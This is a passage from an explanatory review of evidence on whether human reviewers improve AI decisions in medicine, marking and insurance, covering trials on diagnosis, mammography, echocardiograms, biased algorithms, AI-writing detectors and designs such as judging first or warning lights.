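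In the trial, 101 US physicians wrote management plans for six cases each. For two cases they could use the internet and standard reference works but no AI. For another two they could use GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and for the last two they could use any resources they liked. An automated grader scored each plan for including the right actions and avoiding harmful ones, with serious errors counting most.

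The physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, and the difference was larger among those who used it. But their plans still scored lower than those of leading AI systems working alone. They often consulted the AI only briefly, sending an average of 1.8 messages per case. In the chat records, GPT-5.4 suggested many appropriate actions that the physicians did not include in their plans.

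The physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had not suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their actual plans and the advice they got from GPT-5.4. This doesn't show that the combination would beat the best AI working alone, because GPT-5.4 may have recommended less in a short chat than it would have if asked for a complete plan. Accepting every suggestion and adding only what the AI left out would also be a strange way for a doctor to review its advice.

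The scoring may have favoured the AI systems. The grader counted an action as missing unless the plan stated it, and a busy doctor may leave out a step she would take, such as telling the patient to come back if the fever returned. The lists of possible actions also came from eight language models, so good ideas that only a doctor would have may be missing from them. But Wu and colleagues gave people and models nearly the same instructions, including a request to be complete, so these problems probably don't explain the whole gap.

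By themselves, the AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% if the doctor had done nothing. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, so a reviewer who only deleted wrong sentences would leave most of them uncorrected.

### Cardiologists change half of the drafts, whoever wrote them

An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart. A technician called a sonographer usually prepares a preliminary report, which a cardiologist then checks. In the AI ECHO INSIGHT trial, presented in November 2026, an AI prepared some of the preliminary reports, and the cardiologists couldn't tell which ones (Buzby, 2026, *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*).

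*AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that cardiologists made substantial changes to 50.6% of AI drafts and 49.7% of drafts written by sonographers and other cardiologists. They spent on average 4.6 minutes on an AI draft and 8.5 minutes on a report without AI. Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who did not take part in the study, told Medical News Today that this comparison is "a little misleading" because cardiologists often start from a sonographer's draft. Those in the study took 282 seconds to review a sonographer's draft and 274 seconds to review an AI draft.

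The AI performed about as well as the sonographers but worse than the cardiologists who wrote drafts. It was better at judging how well the heart pumps and worse at assessing aortic stenosis, a narrowed valve that may need replacing. A change to any one of 15 measurements counted as substantial, so an overall figure of about 50% can hide a difference that matters a great deal to some patients.

The trial had no independent measure of who was right. If a cardiologist changed a draft, she may have corrected an error, introduced one, or preferred a different grade for a borderline valve. Experienced cardiologists often disagree about such grades, so they would probably change many drafts even if every draft were defensible. The results show that an AI can take over the sonographer's part in drafting without adding to the cardiologist's work, but not whether the cardiologist's review makes the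 report more accurate, or whether patients would have been as safe with the AI's draft unchanged.

### One radiologist or two?

AI's best results from a large trial with real patients are in breast-cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to either this standard reading or one in which an AI first scored the mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who made the final decision (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

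The final results concern interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They include cancers that radiologists missed and cancers that grew quickly after the scan. Particle News' *AI-backed mammograms cut later breast cancer diagnoses by 12%* gives the main figures.

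| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

In earlier analyses of the same trial, AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

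The 12% fall in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. With about 53,000 women in each group, it amounts to roughly 82 cancers instead of 93. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no worse than the usual kind, and it did show that. For a health service short of radiologists, equal safety with 44% less reading is already a strong result.

The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. Going by the figures, radiologists with AI found about 1.5 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by 0.2 per 1,000. So only about one in seven of the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding the others early may save lives if they were going to grow, but some breast cancers never cause harm, and a woman with one of those gains nothing from treatment.

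MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with pairs of radiologists who didn't. It shows that AI can replace much of the second radiologist's work, but not whether the remaining radiologist makes the AI more accurate, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. It also can't separate the benefit of the AI's marks from the benefit of sending the riskiest scans to two radiologists. MASAI therefore doesn't refute Agarwal's advice to keep people and AI apart, even though its radiologists saw the marks.

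### The argument for removing the reviewer

If an AI is more accurate than the person checking it, the AI will be right in most of their disagreements on yes-or-no questions. In the earlier example, the AI is right 88% of the time and the doctor 75%. If they disagree about 25 cases in every 100, the AI must be right in 19 of those cases and the doctor in 6. A doctor who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin is right about 82% of the time, and one who always defers to the AI is right 88% of the time. To do better than 88%, she has to overrule the AI correctly more often than she overrules it wrongly.

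As the residual-error formula implies, this gets harder as the AI improves, because fewer cases remain in which the doctor can help. EchoNext is an AI that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Its developers found that it did significantly better alone than cardiologists did, even when the cardiologists could see its results, according to AJMC's *AI-Enhanced ECG Expanding Access and Reducing Costs for Patients*. Cardiologists normally look for structural disease with an ultrasound scan, so they may have had little basis for judging when EchoNext was wrong. Google's test of g-AMIE had a similar result in a different task, since the panel thought that physicians' review had worsened more of its diagnoses than it had improved.

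Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move from reviewing every output to auditing AI systems, because clinicians can't keep up with the volume. They also found that review by a second AI model improved the advice in some combinations, particularly when a strong model gave the final answer and the models came from different companies. In university marking, however, models from three companies tended to make the same mistakes, so a second model isn't always a useful check.

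### What the reviewer knows and the AI doesn't

Defenders of human review reply that people have information the AI lacks. Agarwal's results support this, because the radiologists' readings contained useful information beyond the AI's estimate. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is a likely cause if the patient has had a persistent cough, and cancer becomes more likely if not, but the AI had no access to that information.

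But this advantage partly reflects what information the developers could give the AI. Clinical histories are difficult to use for training because of privacy law and the work of removing names. Newer language models can read a patient's record if a hospital lets them, and those in the NOHARM study received the same written cases as the physicians. They still lack information that nobody has written down, such as how ill a patient looks or whether she will be able to take a medicine four times a day. A reviewer who works only from the screen lacks it too. Context is therefore a good reason to keep the doctor who has met the patient, but a weaker reason to send the case to another doctor who works only from the record.

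The other reply is that a reviewer protects people from rare or new failures, which an accuracy trial may never include. An AI might fail because a hospital buys a different scanner or a new disease appears. Physicians were poor reviewers in the heart-sound experiment, but they were still right in about 58% of cases when the AI was wrong every time.

As a rough calculation, suppose review lowers accuracy by one percentage point when the AI is working normally, and raises it from 0% to 58% when the AI has broken down. Review then raises overall accuracy only if the AI has broken down in more than about 1.7% of cases. The Massachusetts essay-scoring fault affected 0.19% of scores. By this measure, checking every output would be a bad way to guard against a fault that rare, though it could be worthwhile if errors made during a breakdown are much more harmful than ordinary ones.

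A hospital might also detect a breakdown without having a person check every case, for example by watching for a sudden change in how often the AI reports cancer. This can catch failures that affect many patients at once, but not a wrong answer for a single patient with an unusual disease, because one case won't stand out in the statistics. Catching that error requires someone to look at the patient's case and notice that the AI's answer doesn't fit.

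### Which tasks suit a combination?

The case for letting an AI decide without human review is strongest when it has all the relevant evidence, the question has a definite answer, and the AI is clearly more accurate than the available reviewers. Reading an electrocardiogram for structural heart disease may be such a task. Ruling out a particular condition on a chest X-ray may be another when the AI is confident, although the AI in Agarwal's experiment should leave uncertain cases to a radiologist.

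People and AI can improve on each other more easily when making a plan than when answering a yes-or-no question. If a doctor and an AI disagree about whether a lung contains an opacity, only one of their answers can be used. If one suggests a blood test and the other suggests checking for a drug interaction, the patient can have both. Similarly, a teacher can add a point that the AI missed in its comments on a student's essay without deleting anything useful. Combining suggestions this way works only if the reviewer thinks about the case independently.

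In breast screening, a second reader may spot something on a mammogram that the first reader missed. A second reading can be worthwhile even if it adds some false alarms, since missing a cancer is usually worse than calling a healthy woman back for another test.

None of the marking studies in the previous section compares the accuracy of a teacher with AI against both a teacher alone and an AI alone. No teacher reviewed the AI marks that Corsi and colleagues studied, and the Greek experiment did not use a real AI, so it could not measure an AI's accuracy.

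If such a study used the teacher's own mark as the standard, the teacher alone could never be wrong and the AI could at best match her. Studies of chest X-rays face the same problem. Researchers would need several senior examiners to agree on a mark for each essay, much as Agarwal's five specialists did for each X-ray, and then compare that mark with those from the teacher alone, the AI alone and the teacher with AI.

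Until someone does this, the argument for removing the reviewer is weak for long essays, because it depends on the AI being the better marker. The models that Corsi and colleagues tested put more than half the essays in a different class from the one the university gave. The argument could be stronger for short answers with a clear mark scheme, where an AI has less to judge and a tired teacher may well make more mistakes.

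## Does human review catch unfair or unethical decisions?

A hospital might diagnose everyone correctly and still offer treatment less readily to some groups than to others who are just as ill. Reviewers seldom catch this kind of unfairness, because they see one case at a time. They are more likely to notice that a decision is wrong for a particular person, if their employer gives them time to look and lets them disagree.

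### A bias that no single file shows

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost and treated high cost as a sign of high need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software understated Black patients' needs. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the bias would have raised Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

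A check of the software's accuracy would have found little wrong, since it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Hospitals also asked doctors to consider patients with somewhat lower scores, but the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. A doctor who opens one Black patient's file sees a sick person with a middling score, which is not unusual. She would see the problem only by comparing him with white patients who had the same score.

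Such a gap can be large yet invisible in any one file. Suppose a hospital offers extra nursing support to patients who score at least 60 out of 100. Two groups have identical needs, and their correct scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, but the AI scores everyone in group B four points too low.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average correct score | 50 | 50 |
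| Average AI score | 50 | 46 |
| Patients offered support | 252 | 175 |

A nurse reviews the file of a woman in group B who scored 57 and should have scored 61. The nurse's own estimate could easily be off by 10 points in either direction, so 57 looks reasonable to her. All 77 patients who wrongly miss out have scores between 56 and 60, and each looks like an ordinary near miss. But if someone compared the nurses' estimates with the AI's scores for 100 patients in group B, most of the random disagreement would cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about one point in the average difference. A four-point shortfall would then be obvious, unless the nurses shared the AI's bias.

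Someone also has to decide how large a gap is unfair. Laux and Ruschemeier imagine a company that sells hiring software and considers it fair if it selects minority applicants at 80% or more of the rate for the most successful group. The hospital's AI, at 69%, would fail that test. However, they argue that a person overseeing the software would have to apply EU discrimination law rather than the seller's figure. That law has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics, so she may have no clear threshold.

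People asked to oversee a system also tend to go back to checking single cases. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants who were supposed to oversee an AI grader started re-marking all the tests by hand. Some then decided to focus on unusual answers, scores of zero or full marks, and students whom the AI had failed by giving too few points. These are sensible ways to find individual mistakes. Checking near misses would even lead a reviewer to the 77 patients in the example, but she still couldn't tell them from patients who had missed the threshold fairly.

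### Does it help to show reviewers the bias?

A hospital could work out the group pattern separately and show it to the reviewer as she decides. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried this with 48 non-experts who granted or refused parole to fictional prisoners. They decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. With the chart, their decisions were less biased by ethnicity and sex than when they decided alone, and marginally fairer than with only the recommendation.

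The AI's recommendations in this experiment treated the groups equally throughout, and the researchers generated the bias figures at random. The chart may therefore have made people watch for their own prejudices, but there was no bias in the AI for them to correct.

Daish and colleagues assigned copies of each criminal record equally to Black and white men and women to keep existing prejudice out of the cases. A hospital could test an AI in a similar way by changing the race in a copy of a patient's file and checking whether the score changes. This test would not have exposed the bias in the software that Obermeyer studied, though, because the software didn't use race and the bias came from the cost data.

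In a much larger experiment, knowing that an AI was biased did not stop professionals from following it. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how gender and nationality had affected each applicant's grade, so the bias was visible in every case.

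The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. They didn't follow either closely, choosing the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when the grades were two points apart. Yet those with the discriminatory AI favoured men, whereas those without an AI tended to favour women. The fair AI removed the bias in favour of women but not the bias over nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

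Money may explain some of this. The professionals earned more when the applicants they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by following either AI than by using their own judgement. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A doctor who works for an insurer is in much the same position, although hiring and lending differ from medicine and teaching.

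### A doctor's name on an insurance denial

American health insurers employ doctors to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and patients rely on those doctors to make sure the decision isn't purely financial. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes what allegedly happened to Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped because an algorithm called nH Predict had estimated that he needed no more. His family paid for his care for nearly a year after that, until he died.

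nH Predict compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care he should need. According to Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, internal documents showed that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the algorithm, had a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 19-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, though the target may have applied to an average across many patients. Either way, a reviewer with such a target would have little freedom to act on what she saw in a patient's file.

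UnitedHealth disputes this account. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and that the company doesn't use it to decide coverage.

Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them, but let the contract claims continue. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that UnitedHealthcare's documents had promised members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The main question now is whether they did. In the same order, issued in March 2026, the court required the company to hand over documents on the algorithm's purpose, staff incentives and the work of its internal AI Review Board. It also cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's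 denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The court did not decide whether the algorithm had made the decisions.

The plaintiffs also want to recover part of members' premiums. In their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), filed in August, they argue that the policies were worth less than they cost because members didn't receive the review process they paid for. Under the timetable in Elkins (2026), *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

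The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals of nH Predict denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. News reports often call the 90% nH Predict's error rate, though it covers only appealed denials. Out of 1,000 denials, about two would be appealed and roughly two reversed. The share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.2% to nearly 100%, depending on how many of the 998 unchallenged denials were wrong.

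Figures for all Medicare Advantage plans are more informative. Potter reports that these plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people, denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, including denials made without algorithms. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so the plans reversed around 300,000 decisions. Whoever approved the reversed denials had either missed something or lacked information that the appeal supplied.

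Doctors at Cigna allegedly had almost no time to notice problems with the claims they denied. ProPublica (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that a system called PxDx flagged claims where the test or treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and that doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says PxDx is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI, and that it reviews claims after patients have been treated. Patients are still suing over it, and their complaint describes about one denial a second, according to Potter.

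Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. If the reports are right, Cigna's doctors could not have caught an unfair denial however conscientious they were. (The section on healthcare law covers what statutes now require of insurers' doctors.)

### When software accuses a student

Universities face a similar problem with software that estimates whether an AI wrote a student's essay. A lecturer is supposed to consider the result before anyone accuses the student, but the essay may contain nothing that would settle the question. While a doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a scan can order another test, the lecturer has only the same text and her own impression of it.

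In August 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector made by the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin. The university pointed out that students had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so even at the 1% false positive rate Turnitin claimed, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 papers as AI-written.

The rate can be much higher for some students. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made very few such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. This is probably because detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary. The sample was small,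 Turnitin's detector was not among the seven, and newer detectors may do better.

Suppose students used AI to write 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 80 of those 100 along with 1% of the honest essays. Nine of its 89 flags are false, or about 10%. If it flags 5% of honest essays by students working in a second language, and they cheat at the same rate as everyone else, 36% of the flags against them are false. A lecturer who has learned from experience that flags are usually right will be wrong about these students far more often than about other students.

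ABC News reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Staff responded to flags by asking accused students for handwritten notes and even their internet search histories to show they had done the work themselves. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript showed "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs.

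The university called ABC's figures overstated, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. It also said it dismissed any case based only on the detector, though several students told ABC this was not their experience. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

The dismissals suggest that human review caught many weak accusations, although a dismissed case doesn't prove that a student was innocent. But for the nursing student, the review came too late to prevent much of the harm. Staff had largely left students to disprove the software's result. They might have done better to talk to each student about the essay before opening a case, since someone who wrote it can usually explain why she made a particular argument. An accusation is about as harsh as an AI's output can be, and teachers in the Greek experiment deferred more to an AI when its output was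 harsh.

### What can a person add besides accuracy?

According to *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025), human oversight is supposed to make decisions fairer partly by reducing bias and partly by making a particular person accountable. A reviewer who is bad at reducing bias might still be worth having if she knows the circumstances of the person affected, can explain the decision, or can be persuaded to change it.

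Knowing someone's circumstances can make a reviewer's decision fairer or less fair. One lecturer in the focus groups for OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* objected that an AI marker has no access to the conversations and ideas a student has shared with staff. But many British universities hide students' names from markers so that this kind of knowledge won't affect the mark. The recruiters and bankers in the European experiment also thought their value lay in judging each applicant's situation, yet they used some of their freedom to favour the kinds of people they preferred. Circumstances are a better reason for human judgement when a student asks for an extension after a bereavement, or a patient can't get to a clinic, than when someone is marking an exam.

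Students seem to value explanations partly because of who gives them. When the researchers kept AI feedback to the same length as human feedback, staff and students in the focus groups struggled to tell them apart. Even so, some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work, and one from Manchester said that after bad AI feedback it might feel as if nobody important had received the essay. These students wanted a lecturer to have read their work, which an AI can't provide however good its comments are. Only 11 students took part, so the University of Cambridge's statement that "many" students would feel cheated overstates the finding.

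A lecturer who approves an AI's comments without reading the essay deceives the student, even if every comment is right and the mark is fair, because she lets the student believe that somebody read the work.

Patients may have a similar complaint if their doctor doesn't mention the AI. Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, imagines a patient whose doctor tells her that a scan shows no tumour, and who learns weeks later that an algorithm made that judgement. American courts already consider whether a different surgeon operated, a trainee took part or an outside firm read the scan to be relevant to a patient's consent. Rodriguez argues that the same principle covers AI, and proposes requiring doctors to tell patients when it has meaningfully shaped a diagnosis or treatment decision.

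The proposed rule would not require doctors to explain how the AI works, and it would not let patients veto its use. This makes the rule practical but limits what it achieves. A patient who dislikes the AI can ask questions or switch providers, but not everyone can switch. It may also be hard to say when an AI's role becomes meaningful. Software that only changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans could still delay a diagnosis.

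Many people want to be asked about the use of AI, not just told. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 104 of 146 parents and carers (71%) said they would like hospitals to ask permission before using AI to interpret their child's scans. Doctors may be open to disclosure too, since 89% of the junior doctors in *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* thought clinicians should tell patients when AI is used. That survey was small, and doctors who support disclosure in principle may still struggle to find time for the conversation.

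Patients also want to be able to question and correct an AI's judgements, according to a research review, *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*. They are also unsure whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor is responsible. The insurance appeals suggest that human review works best when patients object. A patient who appeals tells the reviewer what is wrong and often supplies new evidence, so the reviewer doesn't have to find the error unprompted. But few people appeal, and those who are very ill or don't know their rights are probably the least likely to.

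### Does a person's presence only reassure?

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people to consider a city that uses an algorithm to find illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated the decision-maker as more able and more benevolent when a person worked with the algorithm than when it decided alone. The experiment measured only these impressions, and participants had no evidence that the person made the decisions any better. But two earlier studies that the paper cites found no significant difference in how fair people thought the process was when a human supervised an algorithm.

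Hospitals have a particular interest in how human review works. In a survey reported in the University of Michigan's *Adults don't trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm*, 65.8% of adults had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science describes two experiments, led by Jungmin Choi and Yeun Joon Kim and published in 2026, on how people react when patients are harmed. People were more likely to blame the hospital, complain and consider suing if AI had been involved than if only a human physician had. They reacted less strongly when they saw the physician as actively working with the AI rather than just relying on it.

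People therefore seem to care about what the doctor does as well as whether one is present. But they were reacting to how involved the doctor appeared to be. Real patients usually can't watch a radiologist work, and "reviewed by a physician" could describe either a careful reading or a 1.2-second click. A hospital could reduce complaints by describing its doctors as closely involved, without giving them more time to look at the scans.

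A reviewer who only signs off on an AI's decision still gives the patient someone to complain to, which has some value. But she can't explain a decision she hasn't examined or correct a fault she hasn't had time to find. Rodriguez proposes telling patients that AI took part, but they would learn more from knowing whether the radiologist had examined the scan herself or only approved the AI's report.

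## Which ways of organising review make it more effective?

A hospital can ask radiologists to read each scan before seeing the AI's report, warn them when the AI is likely to be wrong, or send them only the doubtful scans. Schools have similar choices with marking. Researchers have tested several of these designs, and so far pointing reviewers to likely errors looks more promising than asking them to judge every case first. But careful review still takes time, and hospitals and schools usually buy AI to save time.

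### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Most of the review described so far is sequential, meaning the reviewer sees the AI's answer and then decides whether to change it. In parallel review, the person and the AI judge the same case independently, and somebody compares their answers. A reviewer who commits to her own answer first can't have anchored on the AI's, so one would expect her to catch more errors.

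In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, Xu, Hu and colleagues tested whether it matters if physicians see an AI's suggestion before or after giving their own answer. Each of 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three diagnoses for each, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answers. The others saw the suggestion alongside the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden. The final answers of the two groups were about equally accurate.

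Whether physicians saw the AI's suggestion first seemed to affect how much they relied on it. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Among physicians who received a written explanation from a language model, showing the AI's suggestion first raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, says the order mattered almost as much as who the reviewer was.

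That is too strong, because each of the experiment's eight versions had only about 19 physicians, so 19 points amounts to about four people. The label "deferential" is also loose. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the images, and each physician saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong. If those images were no harder than the rest, a physician who ignored the AI would still have had a roughly 74% chance of getting them all wrong and being counted as deferential.

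In the heart-sound experiment, where the AI got steadily worse, judging first did not help. In the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% of those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 physicians in each group and large differences between individuals, that gap could be chance. The more informative result is that physicians who judged first gave up correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues found that these physicians' initial judgements stayed about as accurate throughout, while their final answers got worse.

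Schlicker and colleagues suspect that their instructions contributed to this, because they had told the physicians that the AI was 96% accurate in testing. As the AI failed, the physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's keeps the AI from influencing a reviewer's initial judgment, but she still has to decide what to do when the AI disagrees.

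When the AI is good, doctors may do better if they see its answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a customised GPT-4. Either the doctor or the AI answered first, and the system then listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. The three-point difference could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's answers, and the AI alone scored 87%, so moving towards its answer usually helped.

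In their trial, the AI also anchored on the doctor's diagnoses. When the doctor went first, the software passed her diagnoses to the AI along with the case. The AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, then included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. An AI that has seen the doctor's answer gives a poor second opinion, so the software should withhold her answer until the AI has produced its own.

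The order alone therefore doesn't make much difference to accuracy, and its effect probably depends on how good the AI is. A better reason to have doctors judge first is that it leaves a record of their opinion before they consulted the AI. With that record, Everett and colleagues could see that doctors who went first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases after consulting the AI and made them worse in 8%. A hospital that stores only the final answer can't tell whether its AI is correcting doctors or misleading them.

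### Explanations work better for people who can check them

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations of an AI's output reduce automation bias. Hospitals often hope that explanations will make an AI easier to check, and *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" to reduce this bias.

Xu and colleagues compared an AI prediction alone with three kinds of explanation: a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most, similar images, and a written explanation from a language model. They tested these on the physicians and on 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole. The written explanation had the largest effect on the public, whether the AI was right or wrong.

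| Effect on the public's accuracy | Prediction alone | With a written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| AI wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

The explanation raised laypeople's performance by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If those effects held at other levels of accuracy, laypeople would do better with the explanation whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, so a good AI may well help them more if it gives explanations. But reviewers are there to catch the AI's errors, and the explanation made laypeople worse at that. A teacher covering an unfamiliar subject may be in much the same position as these laypeople.

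Physicians improved less with a written explanation (17.7 points) than with the prediction alone (25.8 points). Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. That could matter in a clinic, where a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague.

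The physicians did hardly any worse when the AI was wrong, but they were so seldom right without AI that their accuracy had little room to fall. This result is therefore weak evidence for Columbia DBMI's description of their expertise as a firewall. Even with the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time, compared with 79% for the AI. Medical students doing the same task deferred to the AI somewhat more, so experience probably offers some protection, though this experiment was poorly suited to measuring how much.

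Specialists may benefit more from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone, and that the gain didn't depend on experience. They could compare each explanation with features they already knew. Jabbour's study of respiratory failure used heat maps on chest X-rays as explanations. Clinicians with a biased AI scored 61.7% without the heat maps and 63.9% with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. That difference was not significant. A hospital should therefore test explanations on the people who will use them, including some cases where the AI is wrong, before counting them as a safeguard.

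### A traffic light from three other models

An explanation usually supports the AI's answer, while a warning gives the reviewer a reason to doubt it. A warning that varies from case to case also helps her decide where to spend her time.

Qazi and colleagues, who had found that flawed ChatGPT advice misled physicians in Pakistan, tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw a general cue, ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a cue specific to each case. For the second cue, three language models from different families rated the recommendation's accuracy, and their average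 was shown as a number and a red, amber or green light.

Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. In the group's earlier trial, flawed recommendations had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, so the warnings may offset about half of that drop. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians.

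The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, but the light probably accounted for most of the effect. A benchmark score is the same for every case, so it can't show a physician which recommendation is wrong. If the AI performs worse in the clinic than on the benchmark, the score might even do harm, as the 96% figure may have done in the heart-sound experiment.

Tests with planted errors may also overstate how well this kind of warning works. The researchers inserted the mistakes, so three other models that got the answer right had a good chance of detecting them. When a model makes a mistake of its own, other models may make the same one, as often happened with the psychology essays in the OpRaise study. A light based on those models' agreement would often have shown green for a wrong mark.

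The danger depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared marks from five models with human marks. On structured physics questions, the models ranked answers in much the same order as people did. On 55 physics essay scripts, the models' ranking had almost no relation to the human ranking, even after the researchers showed them marked examples. The examples did bring the average AI mark close to the human average, so a school that checked only averages would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. Unreliable human marks may explain part of this result, but a warning system built from these models would be of little use to someone marking essays.

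### Sending teachers only the doubtful answers

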